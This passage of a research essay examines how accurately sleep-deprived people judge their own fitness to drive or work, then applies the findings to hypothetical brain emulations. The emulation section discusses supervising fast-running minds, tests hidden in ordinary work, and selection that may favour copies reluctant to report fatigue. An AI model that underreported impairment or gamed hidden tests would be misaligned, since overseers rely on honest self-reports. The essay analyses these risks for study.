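The explanations imply different remedies. If people have lost their reference point, reminding them what being rested feels like should raise their sleepiness ratings. If they are missing their own mistakes, showing them their scores should correct their performance estimates at once, and practice at spotting mistakes might also help. If masking is the cause, a quieter setting should be enough to raise their ratings. But if sleepiness depends on a separate or faster process, none of these measures should make people feel sleepier, because the feeling really has levelled off. People could still learn from their scores how far to discount that feeling.

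Feedback was incidental to the 2003 experiments, and every group saw its reaction times, so we can't tell whether ratings would have been flatter without them. Hao and colleagues' participants also saw their times, but they rated themselves before each test, when their latest results were nearly two hours old. Boardman and colleagues' 2018 experiment gives slightly more reason to think feedback helps. Sleepless participants judged their PVT speed more accurately than their subtraction, possibly because they were shown their reaction times, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

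A proper test would restrict people's sleep for two weeks and randomly assign them to see no performance scores, their current scores, or their current scores beside those from when they were rested. A fourth group could practise estimating its lapses beforehand, with corrections after each attempt. Everyone would rate their sleepiness and estimate their lapses daily. If seeing scores improved the estimates without changing the sleepiness ratings, that would suggest that the feeling of sleepiness had levelled off. If seeing the rested scores also raised the sleepiness ratings, it would be much more plausible that people's idea of normal had shifted.

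## Self-reports of fitness in driving, aviation and shift work

Tired people don't see a count of their lapses on the road or at work, yet safety often depends on their own judgement of whether they are fit to continue. Drivers decide for themselves whether to stop, and American airline pilots must declare themselves fit before each flight. Research on drivers gives a fair idea of when to trust such judgements, but nearly all of it concerns a single night of short or missed sleep rather than weeks of short sleep.

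### Drivers' sleepiness ratings

Drivers usually feel sleepy before they drive badly. Cai and colleagues reviewed 34 driving studies in *I think I'm sleepy, therefore I am* (2021) and concluded that drivers are aware of their sleepiness and that high ratings predict crashes and drifting out of lane. The link between ratings and driving was stronger in simulators than on real roads, and ratings matched bodily signs of drowsiness more closely than driving performance. In *Perception of simulated driving performance after sleep restriction and caffeine* (2007), Biggs, Smith and colleagues cite Horne and Baulk's 2004 study of 38 sleep-restricted drivers as a sign that people judge their physiological sleepiness accurately, because the drivers' ratings rose as their brain activity changed.

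In *Feeling sleepy?*, Anderson, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness in a real vehicle. Sixteen shift workers drove a minivan round a closed track for two hours, once after a night's sleep and once after a night shift, and rated their sleepiness every 15 minutes. A safety observer with a second brake sat beside them and had to brake to prevent a crash in 11 of the 15-minute periods, ten of them after a night shift. Before every near-crash, the driver had rated their sleepiness at 7 or more on the nine-point Karolinska scale, and in 90 per cent of cases had reported struggling to keep their eyes open.

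Three cut-offs, based on sleepiness, blurred vision and nodding off, caught every near-crash but also flagged 23 to 36 per cent of the periods without one. With about 200 such periods, that means roughly four to seven false alarms for each near-crash. Stopping would still have been reasonable in most of these cases, since a driver can be dangerously sleepy without needing the emergency brake in the next 15 minutes.

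Drivers' sleepiness ratings predicted near-crashes much better than less serious events. A rating given before a near-crash was higher than one given before an uneventful period about 90 per cent of the time. For drifting out of lane, the figure was 65 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Drivers also leave their lane for reasons unrelated to sleepiness, which may explain part of the difference. But ratings were only slightly better at predicting microsleeps, in which the brain shows sleep-like activity for a few seconds.

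The experimenters asked drivers to rate their sleepiness every 15 minutes, but ordinary drivers may never rate it at all. The drivers tested after a night shift had also slept for less than half an hour on average. Someone in a second week of short nights might never reach a rating of 7, because two weeks with four hours in bed a night raised the Pennsylvania volunteers' sleepiness ratings only modestly. A rule that depends on high ratings could therefore miss a driver whose attention was lapsing often.

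### Drivers' estimates of their own driving

Drivers seem worse at predicting their own performance. In *Fatigue, sleep restriction, and performance in automobile drivers* (2003), Philip and colleagues had ten young men drive 1,000 kilometres on a French motorway, once after 8.5 hours of sleep and once after two. Every two hours, the men predicted their performance and took a reaction-time test. They also made predictions and took the test in a laboratory after a normal night's sleep. After the short night, some reacted 650 milliseconds more slowly than in the laboratory. A car at 75 miles an hour travels more than 20 metres in that time. The men's predictions correlated with their reaction times in the laboratory (−0.58) but not on the road.

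Philip and colleagues concluded that self-monitoring is unreliable in real conditions. The experiment doesn't show that lack of sleep was the cause, because the men's predictions also failed to match their reaction times when they drove after a full night's sleep. The men did notice a change after the short night, rating themselves much sleepier and more fatigued.

Biggs and colleagues asked people to predict their own driving performance. Twelve young adults had nine hours in bed before one session and four hours before two others. In each session they drove a simulator for half an hour in the early afternoon, took a 30-minute break and drove again. During the break on the short-sleep days, they swallowed a capsule containing either a placebo or 100 milligrams of caffeine, about as much as an espresso, without knowing which. Every five minutes they rated their sleepiness and predicted how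 steadily they would hold their lane over the next five minutes.

Before the capsule, the short sleepers' predictions of their own driving closely followed their sleepiness, with average correlations of 0.76 and 0.85 on the two days. The correlations between predictions and actual lane drift were 0.56 and 0.46, and neither was statistically significant. But each drive yielded only about six predictions, so this is weak evidence that people could not foresee how well they would drive. As a group, they correctly expected to drive worse after short sleep.

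More worryingly, people who took the inactive capsule and rested for half an hour felt less sleepy and expected to drive better, but their lane-keeping did not improve significantly. Biggs and colleagues had expected caffeine to cause this overconfidence. Caffeine did improve driving, but people who took it still thought they were driving worse than when rested, even though their driving scores no longer differed significantly from rested ones.

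Self-ratings may also fail to show an employer which drivers are dangerous. In *Poorer objective but not subjective driving performance*, Nguyen, Dunbar and colleagues (2025) kept 32 adults awake for 29 hours and gave them five hour-long simulated drives. They sorted the participants by their worst results into 16 vulnerable and 16 resistant drivers. The two groups rated both their sleepiness and their driving similarly until the last drive, 25 hours after waking. Ratings taken just before each drive did not differ between the groups at any point.

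When drivers rated their driving as "okay", the midpoint of the scale, the vulnerable drivers' steering deviated by an average of 77 centimetres, compared with 32 for the resistant drivers. In an earlier experiment on the same simulator, people who were short of sleep and had also drunk some alcohol deviated by 40 to 45 centimetres.

This gap does not prove that the vulnerable drivers were unaware of their tiredness. They steered worse even in the first two drives, when they were rested, so they may have been rating themselves against their own usual standard. Sorting people by their driving scores also guarantees a difference in driving. Within one person, ratings followed steering quite well. In the fourth drive, 19 hours after waking, sleepiness ratings accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation in a person's steering, and ratings of driving for about 63 per cent. A driver can therefore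 use these ratings to tell that their driving is getting worse, but an employer can't use them to tell which of two drivers is safer.

### Deciding to stop

Even drivers who know they are sleepy often keep driving. In *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives*, Gaspar and Carney (2023) gave 90 people a 150-mile simulated night drive that started at 11 p.m. or 2.30 a.m., after a day without naps. Participants believed they would earn $50, plus up to $50 more for finishing early, but nothing if they crashed or left the road. They could stop at rest areas to nap, walk around or drink coffee.

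Nearly half of the drivers in the simulator never stopped at a rest area. Drivers who rated themselves 9, the sleepiest point on the scale, stopped at 7 of 30 rest areas, and those who rated themselves 8 stopped at 10 of 71. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of stopping by 84 per cent, while weaving and eyelid closure had no significant effect on the decision. These figures may not apply exactly to real roads, because the bonus may have tempted people to continue and a simulated crash carries no risk of injury, but real drivers also have reasons to keep going, such as wanting to get home.

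Gaspar and Carney also concluded that drivers are poor judges of their own drowsiness, because their ratings often disagreed with how long their eyes had been shut in the minute before a rest area. Eyelid closure indicated a less drowsy category than the rating did for 70 per cent of the ratings of 8 or 9, and a drowsier one for 75 per cent of the ratings from 1 to 4.

That conclusion assumes that the eyelid measure was accurate, but weaving increased with sleepiness ratings (P = 0.04) and had no significant relationship with eyelid closure (P = 0.25). The ratings were therefore at least as good a guide to driving as the eyelid measure.

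The experiment more strongly supports the idea that people fail to act on what they feel. Some drivers gave their sleepiness the highest possible rating and still drove past the rest area, so better self-knowledge would not have helped them.

### Declarations of fitness and limits on hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airline crew members to assess their own fitness. Under *14 CFR 117.5* (2012), which was still current in December 2025, each crew member "must affirmatively state he or she is fit for duty" before a flight. The FAA (2015) explained in a legal letter that a crew with four flights in one duty period has to repeat the statement before each flight.

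A pilot's declaration of fitness is partly a forecast, because a pilot who makes it before take-off has to stay fit until landing. One pilot wrote to the FAA to ask whether someone who had been awake for 16 or 18 hours could declare themselves fit. Another letter from the FAA addresses whether a pilot can declare fitness while counting on rest during the flight. Nguyen and colleagues found that ratings just before a drive did not identify the people who then drove badly, which is a reason for caution about pilots' forecasts.

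The rule therefore also bars the airline from assigning a pilot who reports being too fatigued to fly safely, and requires it to stop the duty period of a pilot who reports this partway through. The FAA (2014) explained in another letter that the pilot's statement works together with this second duty. The wider regulation also limits flight and duty time and requires rest, whatever the pilot says. The airline's duty to act on a report protects pilots who feel tired but might face pressure to fly. A pilot who wrongly feels fine won't make a report, so only the limits and rest requirements protect passengers in that case.

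The FAA has acknowledged that the statement is subjective, but its answer, quoted by the law firm Shackelford, is that fatigue training "will increase each flightcrew member's ability to self-assess his or her fatigue levels". Training may help people recognize early symptoms and take them seriously. But if the feeling of sleepiness levels off after a few short nights, paying closer attention to it won't reveal a continuing decline in performance. Training would be more useful against chronic sleep loss if it taught pilots to count the hours they had slept.

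There is good evidence for limiting hours. In *Extended Driving Impairs Nocturnal Driving Performances* (Sagaspe, Taillard and colleagues, 2008), 14 young men drove on a motorway for two, four or eight hours, always finishing at 5 a.m. In the final hour, they crossed the lane markings 2.6 times as often on the four-hour drive as on the two-hour one, and four times as often on the eight-hour drive. Kayser and colleagues describe a study of medical interns whose failures of attention doubled when they worked about 85 hours a week instead of 65.

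Limits on working hours, however, do not control how much workers sleep. Someone with a legal rest period may spend it commuting, looking after children or lying awake in the daytime. Hursh, Balkin and Van Dongen, in *Sleep and Performance Prediction Modeling*, add that fixed limits do not account for time of day and time awake, and so cannot fully prevent impairment. Two hours of driving at 3 a.m. and two hours at 3 p.m. may count equally towards a limit but carry very different risks.

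### Reaction-time tests before duty

Instead of relying on self-reports, an employer can give workers a short reaction-time test, such as the PVT, when they arrive. This measures their speed and lapses at that moment.

The laboratory results suggest how often such a test would miss chronic sleep loss. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the effect sizes that Basner and Dinges reported for the more sensitive PVT scores imply that after five nights with four hours in bed, between one person in nine and one in five would score no worse than when rested. All of them would pass a test based on their own normal score. Some would rightly pass because they tolerate short sleep well, but others might have performed unusually well during the ten-minute test. A shorter test would give lapses less chance to appear.

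Passing a test at the start of a shift is also weak evidence of fitness at the end of it. In the experiment with 42.85-hour days, people who were badly short of sleep reacted quickly two hours after waking and extremely slowly a day later. A test may also not measure the ability the job needs. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people whose PVT performance suffered from sleep loss were not as vulnerable on other tasks, such as the digit symbol test.

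Short alertness tests can give false alarms, because boredom and distraction also cause lapses. A worker who needs the shift can try to pass by making a special effort for a few minutes, or by performing badly on purpose when the employer first records their normal score.

### Steering and eyelid monitors

In-vehicle monitors check for signs of fatigue throughout a journey. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, Volvo's system, the first in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. Many later systems rely mainly on steering, because tired drivers tend to make fewer small corrections and more large, sudden ones. These systems often also use journey time and time of day.

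*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (European Commission, 2021) sets the standard for drowsiness warnings in passenger and goods vehicles that can exceed 70 kilometres an hour. UNECE (2026), the UN commission that oversees international vehicle rules, adopted a regulation based on it in March 2026.

The European standard for drowsiness warning systems is undemanding. A system can pass if it detects drowsiness in more than 40 per cent of cases on average, or 35 per cent if the manufacturer tests it on an open road. The pass criteria set no limit on false alarms, although the regulation includes a general instruction to minimize errors. Drivers can turn the warnings off until they next start the vehicle.

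The test also depends on the self-reports that a monitor might be expected to correct. The system must give a warning by the time drowsiness reaches 8 on the Karolinska scale, and manufacturers normally establish that level by asking test drivers to rate themselves about every five minutes. They may use brain waves or eyelid closure instead, but must show that their threshold is equivalent to a rating of 8. If a badly impaired test driver gives a rating of 5, the lack of a warning does not count as a miss. A monitor could therefore pass without ever detecting drivers whose sleepiness has levelled off while their lapses increase. Optalert, which has a commercial interest because it sells eyelid monitors, objects that validation against the Karolinska scale "is measuring the wrong thing". The objection is sound for people on chronic short sleep.

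Monitors that detect sleepiness from physiological signals vary widely in accuracy. Watling, Hasan and Larue reviewed 21 studies in *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Driver Sleepiness Detection Methods using Physiological Signals*. The systems detected between 39 and 98.8 per cent of sleepy periods and correctly identified between 73 and 98.9 per cent of alert ones. The highest figures came from a simulator study of 15 people, in which software used brain waves to distinguish the first two minutes of a drive from the last two. The software might have detected boredom or any other change over the drive as well as sleepiness.

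The system that caught 39 per cent of microsleeps combined eyelid and steering data, and was apparently tested on the same 16 shift workers whose ratings had preceded every near-crash. It gave false alarms in only 2 per cent of periods without a microsleep. A more sensitive setting would have caught more microsleeps but given more false alarms. Near-crashes and microsleeps are different events, and the two methods used very different thresholds, so these results do not show that ratings beat the monitor. Watling and colleagues concluded that these systems need considerable progress, including tests on new drivers, before they are ready for the road.

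Eyelid monitors can also fail for particular groups. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, older drivers left their lane 2.5 times as often after sleep loss, but only the younger drivers showed longer blinks and more eyelid closure. A monitor set up on young volunteers might therefore fail to warn an older driver who was seriously impaired. People also blink more often when a task becomes less demanding, so frequent blinking does not necessarily indicate sleepiness.

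### Models that predict fatigue

Employers can also estimate fatigue from when people sleep and work, without asking how they feel or testing them. Hursh and colleagues describe a widely known model, SAFTE, that treats the capacity to perform as a reservoir that drains during waking and refills during sleep. Like the models with a drifting set point, it includes a slow process, in which repeated short nights gradually reduce how much the reservoir can hold. The model also includes the effects of the body clock and of grogginess just after waking.

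The model's predictions accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the average performance of the Walter Reed groups. That figure is a much weaker guide to how well the model predicts one person's performance, because averaging removes most of the differences between people. Most such models also leave out caffeine, light, distraction and motivation.

Employers seldom know exactly when their staff slept, so they may have to estimate it from the work schedule. SAFTE's developers trained its method for doing this on recordings from 51 airline pilots and 147 shift workers. The method estimated average sleep to within a minute a day, and correctly predicted whether an individual was asleep or awake 85 to 87 per cent of the time. If that accuracy applies across the whole day, the method is wrong about a given person for more than three hours a day. It would make the same prediction for a pilot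 kept awake by a baby as for a colleague with the same schedule who slept through the night.

These errors matter less when a company compares two work schedules, which is how most employers use the models. If one schedule would make the average worker more fatigued than the other, the company can change it before anyone works it. To decide whether a particular person is fit to work tonight, the company would need at least a record of that person's actual sleep and some measure of how well they cope with losing it.

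## Whether an emulated mind could be trusted to say it is fit to work

A brain emulation's fitness for work would be easier to judge than a person's. The software running it could log every hour of sleep, so nobody would have to guess from a work schedule, and its operators could copy the mind and test the copies. But it would also behave much like a person, and asking it would still be the quickest way to find out whether it could carry on. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers emulations as a way to supply more trusted human thinking during a critical period in the development of AI. People in a hurry during that period would be tempted to cut the emulations' sleep, so accurate answers could matter a good deal.

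### What a brain emulation is, and how far off

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

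If someone asks the diary model whether it is tired, it will write what the diarist might have written, whatever state the model is in. An emulation's answer would come from the same processes as a person's answer, including any that lead people to misjudge themselves.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and human proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No laboratory has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have run simulations close to the scale of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with much simplified neurons.

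Nobody has yet emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists have mapped completely, as a researcher explains in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Models reproduce some of its behaviour, but the wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to reproduce its brain activity. The same article estimates that a complete map of the mouse brain is 10 to 15 years away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation "likely a few decades away". Both could happen sooner if AI speeds up the work. AI has already helped to cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

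### What writers on emulation say about sleep

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) count activity typical of a brain, such as slow-wave sleep and wakefulness, as a sign that an emulation works at a basic level. They therefore expected an emulation to be able to sleep, though that doesn't mean it would need to.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a society of emulations, or "ems". He expects them to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day (a day as the emulation experiences it), and writes that they need not suffer exhaustion. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) argues that ems would probably still need sleep, because the need is built into the brain and the copy would be accurate enough to include it. In an earlier mailing-list discussion, Sterlynne (1999) replied that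 nobody could be sure whether an uploaded person would need sleep, since nobody knew exactly what sleep was for.

Hanson allows for tiredness within a working day. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent per minute of rest. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6 per cent, and a six-minute break restores it. That rule may be sensible for a single shift, but it would be a poor one after a run of short nights, when even ten hours in bed is not enough for people to recover fully.

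Nobody can yet test an emulation's reports about its own condition, so any claim about how far to trust them, including those made here, is an inference from experiments on people.

### A faithful copy that still needs sleep

If an emulation reproduced a human brain accurately, the findings in humans should apply to it. With four hours of sleep per subjective day, it would report feeling sleepier for a few days and then little further change, while its lapses kept increasing. Its reports would be sincere, but running on a computer would not help it judge its own condition any better than the original person could.

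However, an emulation could be accurate in most respects and wrong in this one. The decline on short nights develops over days and weeks, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the recordings used to build and check models last minutes or hours. A model could match every recording and still lack a process that takes twelve days to develop.

Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail for emulations has eleven levels, and most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need a level between four and six. Level six includes the concentrations of chemicals such as adenosine, but changes in the amounts of proteins come in only at level seven. If the adenosine theory of sleep loss is right, the daily build-up of sleepiness depends on adenosine itself, while the slow decline depends on a growing number of receptors, which are proteins. A level-six emulation might therefore have changing adenosine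 but a fixed number of receptors, so that it would get sleepy every evening but never develop the slow decline.

An employer might welcome an emulation that lacked the slow decline, but could not identify one by asking it how it felt if sleepiness follows only the fast process, because emulations with and without the decline would give much the same ratings. Modellers could also make the opposite mistake, including the slow process but leaving out whatever produces the feeling of sleepiness. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons behave, and adenosine is part of this signalling.

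Researchers could check this fairly directly by putting the person through two weeks of short nights before the scan and recording lapses and sleepiness ratings every day. Because a person's response to sleep loss stays much the same for years, they could then put the emulation through the same schedule and compare its lapses and ratings with the person's. They would have to plan this in advance because the scanning methods that Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on destroy the brain. If the ratings matched but the lapses did not, the emulation would be reporting tiredness as a human would while being impaired in a different way.

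Even a faithful copy's answers would depend on where and when someone asked. Hanson expects ems to work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable surroundings, which could mask their sleepiness. An emulated body clock would also keep its daily cycle, so an operator who always asked in the emulation's early evening would get the most reassuring answers.

### Altered sleep need, or no feeling of tiredness

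Operators would have good reason to reduce an emulation's sleep. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed. A mind that slept eight hours in 24 would spend a third of its hardware budget on sleep. Commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, have suggested that an emulator might run sleep faster than waking, or calculate how a tired brain changes into a rested one and skip the sleep.

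Removing the feeling of tiredness might be simpler, but an emulation that still needs sleep would lose its only internal warning. Sandberg and Bostrom treat some other bodily feelings as optional. They suggest that pain from inflammation may be unnecessary, and they would model hunger only if somebody wanted a realistic response to food. Hunger differs from tiredness because an emulation with no real stomach loses little by not feeling hungry.

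Sleep need and the feeling of tiredness could be changed separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Still feels tired | Never feels tired |
|---|---|---|
| **Still needs sleep** | Gets some warning, as people do, but the feeling soon levels off | Reports feeling fine however impaired it is |
| **No longer needs sleep** | Reports tiredness that means nothing | Reports feeling fine, correctly |

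Both emulations in the right-hand column would give the same answer every day, but only one would be fit to work. A person's report of feeling fine is some evidence, though weak, because severely sleep-deprived people usually do feel sleepy. Without that feeling, an emulation's report would carry no information about sleep loss.

A partial change to an emulation could be more misleading than a complete one. The closest human parallel is modafinil, which raised sleep-deprived people's confidence more than their performance. An adjustment could likewise help an emulation but make its self-assessment less accurate. If the operators then extended its working day because it said it could cope, the extra hours might do more harm than the adjustment had done good.

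Calculating the rested state directly has a similar problem, because engineers would need to check that the brain state they had produced was really a rested one. If they relied on asking the emulation, they would accept any state in which it no longer felt sleepy, even if lapses remained, as they can in people. The emulation might then feel fresh every morning while its performance declined slightly from week to week. Engineers would have to test reaction times and other aspects of performance over many cycles, since a small shortfall in each calculated night could take a long time to show.

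An emulation that never felt tired could still estimate its performance from its results. It is hard to predict whether its estimates would be more or less accurate than a person's. Without tiredness as a cue, it might be too optimistic, but it would also have less reason to underrate itself on tests where it had performed as well as usual. Removing the feeling would change how its estimates related to its scores, so it would be unsafe to assume that the person's old calibration still held.

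### A copy restarted from a rested state

Copying an emulated mind could get more waking work from it without changing its need for sleep. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulated surgeon whose operators save a copy after a full night's sleep and start it at the beginning of the working day. When it gets tired, they let it finish the current surgery, delete it, and start the saved copy again for the next one, so one night's sleep could serve for any number of surgeries.

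Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work in an em economy. They start with the workday and are ended or retired by its close. A spur that worked for 12 hours after waking would stay well within the Pennsylvania group's estimated limit of 15.84 hours awake and could not build up a chronic sleep debt of its own.

Slate Star Codex also describes a less safe hypothetical, in which a thousand copies work for 24 hours and are then deleted. Lapses rise steeply over a single sleepless night, but sleepiness does too, so copies that worked through the night would probably know they were impaired. Using fresh copies would at least avoid the weeks of short sleep in which self-reports are most misleading.

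A fresh copy would have no memory of the work done since the save. It could correctly say that it felt rested and still be unfit to take over an operation halfway through or a negotiation in its third week. Hanson acknowledges that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks. The method suits jobs that don't require carrying anything over, which excludes much skilled work.

Handover notes would help, but the copy that wrote them might be the tired one. If several nights of short sleep had made it notice fewer of its own errors, as happens in people, it might honestly list the problems it knew about but leave out some of its worst mistakes. Its rested successor would have no memory to check the list against. This is less of a worry for a copy at the end of one normal day, so it would be safer to replace copies before they became badly tired.

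The saved state might also be less rested than it seemed. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, many of whom could have slept badly for months. Sandberg and Bostrom think scanning may lose information held in diffusing brain chemicals, although it preserves physical structure. On the adenosine theory, engineers might then start the emulation with a normal amount of adenosine but an abnormally large number of receptors. It would wake up feeling refreshed but perform poorly, and so would every copy made from it.

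Unlike human workers, a thousand copies of one sleep-deprived mind would all have the same weakness at the same time. They would also all say they felt fine, which would be no better evidence than one copy saying so. Before saving a state for repeated use, operators should give the emulation several weeks of full nights of sleep and check its performance throughout.

### Whether an emulation would need sleep at all

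All this could be irrelevant if sleep exists to maintain the body. During sleep, the brain clears waste, cells repair themselves, and an animal saves energy by lying still. An emulation has no cells to repair and produces no waste unless programmed to. Perhaps it could work indefinitely, and any tiredness it felt would be left over from biology.

The objection is reasonable, but some proposed functions of sleep involve processing information. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *6 reasons why your brain needs sleep* describes how the brain replays experiences during sleep, which may help to store them, and a theory that sleep weakens connections that learning strengthened during the day. If connections only got stronger, the brain would eventually become so excitable that it developed epilepsy. An emulation that learned by the same rules would face the same problem, whatever it was made of.

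An emulated mind could also keep a need for sleep that evolved to maintain the body. If adenosine makes people sleepy and slow because the brain evolved to rest when its energy was running down, a faithful emulation would still respond to adenosine, even though it ran on mains electricity and no longer needed rest to restore its energy.

An emulation's needs would therefore depend on what its builders included. Sandberg and Bostrom think it only "somewhat likely" that an emulation would have to model the body's chemical environment. They also suggest that builders could leave out the growth of new neurons if the emulation only had to run faithfully for a few days, without long-term memory consolidation. A version built for short jobs might work well without sleep for three days but fail in the third week in a way no human ever has.

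Researchers could settle by experiment whether a particular emulation needs sleep. They would start several copies from the same saved moment and give some a full night's sleep each night, some four hours and some none. Over subjective months, they would measure attention, new learning, old skills and abnormal brain activity. If the groups stayed equal on every measure, the emulation would not need sleep over that period. If attention held up but memory deteriorated in the copies that slept less, the emulation would need sleep for a reason that a reaction-time test misses. The experiment could be cruel if emulations can suffer, so researchers would have to justify it as they would an experiment on people.

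Until someone had tested how well an emulation works without sleep, its lack of a body would be a poor reason to skip its sleep. The emulation's own opinion that it was fit to work could not replace that test.

### Two weeks in twenty minutes

An emulation on fast hardware could go through weeks of short sleep in less than an hour of its operators' time. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that speed, the Pennsylvania experiment's fourteen days would take about 20 minutes, and its tests, which were two hours apart for the participants, would be 7.2 seconds apart.

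| Event | Subjective time | Outside time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One PVT | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Interval between tests | 2 hours | 7.2 seconds |
| A full night's sleep | 8 hours | 28.8 seconds |
| Hanson's working day | 12 hours | 43.2 seconds |
| Three nights without sleep | 88 hours | 5 minutes 17 seconds |
| The Pennsylvania experiment's short nights | 14 days | 20 minutes 10 seconds |

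A human supervisor would be almost useless at this speed. A supervisor who checked on the emulation once an hour would see it every 42 subjective days. If the emulation reported feeling unfit and asked to stop, and the supervisor took ten seconds to reply, the emulation would wait nearly three subjective hours for the answer. It would therefore need to be able to stop without permission. Automatic checks, or other emulations running at a similar speed, would have to do the routine supervision.

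Every limit and test would also have to use subjective time. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a twelve-hour work limit set by an outside clock would allow 500 subjective days of work. The PVT's 500-millisecond threshold for a lapse would be half a millisecond of outside time. A brief hardware slowdown could make an alert mind look inattentive if an outside clock timed its responses, but not if the clock slowed down with it.

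The same speed would make research far easier. Webb and Agnew's 60 days of short sleep would take less than an hour and a half, and a subjective year would take under nine hours. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that a typical em might work for about a subjective century before its mind became too fragile to compete, which would be roughly five weeks of real time. Operators could run a test that lasted as long as the job, which sleep researchers have never been able to do with people.

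Early emulations may be much slower than this. Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to run more slowly than a brain if computing power turned out to be the bottleneck. At a tenth of human speed, the fortnight would take twenty weeks, and a supervisor could easily keep up.

### Four checks on fitness

An operator could ask the emulation how it feels, give it a reaction-time test, compare its work with that of a rested copy, or limit its work based on its record of time awake. Each would catch problems the others miss.

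| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The emulation's own report | Strong sleepiness, distress, confusion about the job, and problems nobody designed a test for | Decline that continues after the feeling has levelled off, and all sleep loss if the feeling has been removed |
| A reaction-time test against its own rested baseline | Slowing and lapses, whatever it feels | Poor judgement or memory, decline later in the shift, and any impairment already present in the baseline |
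| The same task given to a rested copy | Any decline that changes the results of the actual work | Faults that both copies share, rare lapses, and decline hidden by recent practice |
| A limit set by its record of waking | Too little sleep, before any harm shows | Unusual vulnerability, and unfitness with other causes |

An emulation's waking record would be much better than anything employers have for human staff. Sandberg and Bostrom describe supervising software that would collect diagnostic information and keep backups, and it could presumably record exactly when the emulation slept. Each copy would have to inherit the record. If the record restarted with each copy, an operator could save a mind after a week of short sleep and present the copy as having no history of sleep loss.

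A limit on waking hours is appropriate only if the emulation needs sleep as people do. The 15.84-hour estimate came from unaltered humans, so it would not be useful for a mind whose need for sleep had been changed. Reaction-time tests and comparisons with a copy would still work, because they measure performance whatever its cause.

Differences between people would be less of an obstacle. In Hanson's scenario, most workers are copies of about a thousand very productive people. Operators could put one copy of each through a two-week trial to learn how that mind responds to short sleep. The result should apply reasonably well to the other copies, at least until different experiences changed them.

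Emulations might also find it harder than human workers do to make a special effort for a test. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An operator could hide the test in what looked like ordinary work, so the emulation would not know when to make the effort.

Selection could make emulated minds' self-reports less trustworthy than people's. An economy that copied its most productive workers would favour minds that kept going and seldom asked to stop. Some of these would be resilient, but others might be unusually bad at noticing fatigue or unusually reluctant to mention it, and employers who judged them on short jobs would not find out which. Employers already select people in this way, but an emulated worker, once chosen, could be copied a million times.

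### Why a rested copy would be a better control than any human group

Sleep researchers can't observe how a tired person would have performed at the same moment with enough sleep. They have to compare different people, some of whom would lapse more than others on any schedule, or the same people on different days, when practice or boredom may also have affected their performance.

Researchers could copy an emulated mind and give the two copies different amounts of sleep. The copies would start with the same brain, memories and skill, so if everything else stayed the same, any difference in performance beyond chance would come from the difference in sleep. Researchers would learn how short sleep had affected one particular mind, whereas human experiments can establish only the average effect across a group.

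They could also remove most of the chance. Suppose that a rested mind misses 2 signals in 100 on the PVT and its tired copy misses 8. On a single test each, chance would make the difference between them vary by about 3 lapses, so the result could be misleading. If researchers made 25 copies of each mind at the moment of testing and averaged their scores, that would fall to 0.6. A person would need more than four hours to take the test 25 times, and would be in a worse state by the end than at the beginning. The copies would all start from the same moment, and the original could go on working. (Sandberg and Bostrom expect random noise to make emulations behave slightly differently from one another. In an emulation without noise, the researchers would have to vary the waits between signals.)

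The easiest rested copy to get is one saved before the short nights began, but it would lack everything the working mind had learned since. If performance on a task improves with practice, this difference could hide the effect of lost sleep. Suppose the saved copy scores 70, and the tired mind also scores 70 after two weeks of practice. They look equally fit, but with proper sleep, the practice might have raised the working mind's score to 80. Operators should therefore use a saved copy mainly for tests like the PVT, on which practice makes little difference.

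A better control would be a copy that works through the same two weeks but sleeps full nights. It would learn as it worked, so it would score 80 in this example and reveal the loss. Both copies would need to work the same number of hours, and the short sleeper would have to spend its extra waking time on something else so that it didn't get more practice. This would roughly double the hardware bill, so operators might test a schedule this way once and then rely on cheaper checks.

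A rested control would allow a fair test of self-assessment. Researchers could ask the tired copy how many more signals it expected to miss than the rested copy, then count how many each missed. The question would be about performance rather than sleepiness, and the answer would not depend on the tired copy's memory of being rested. Repeating the test every day for two weeks would show whether the tired copy's estimates rose with the growing gap in performance or levelled off as sleepiness ratings do.

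Comparing the two copies would not reveal a fault in the original scan or the model. Both copies would have the fault, so they would agree with each other while performing worse than the person did. To detect this, researchers would need the person's own results from before the scan. On work with no clear right answer, they would also have to judge which copy had done better when the two disagreed.

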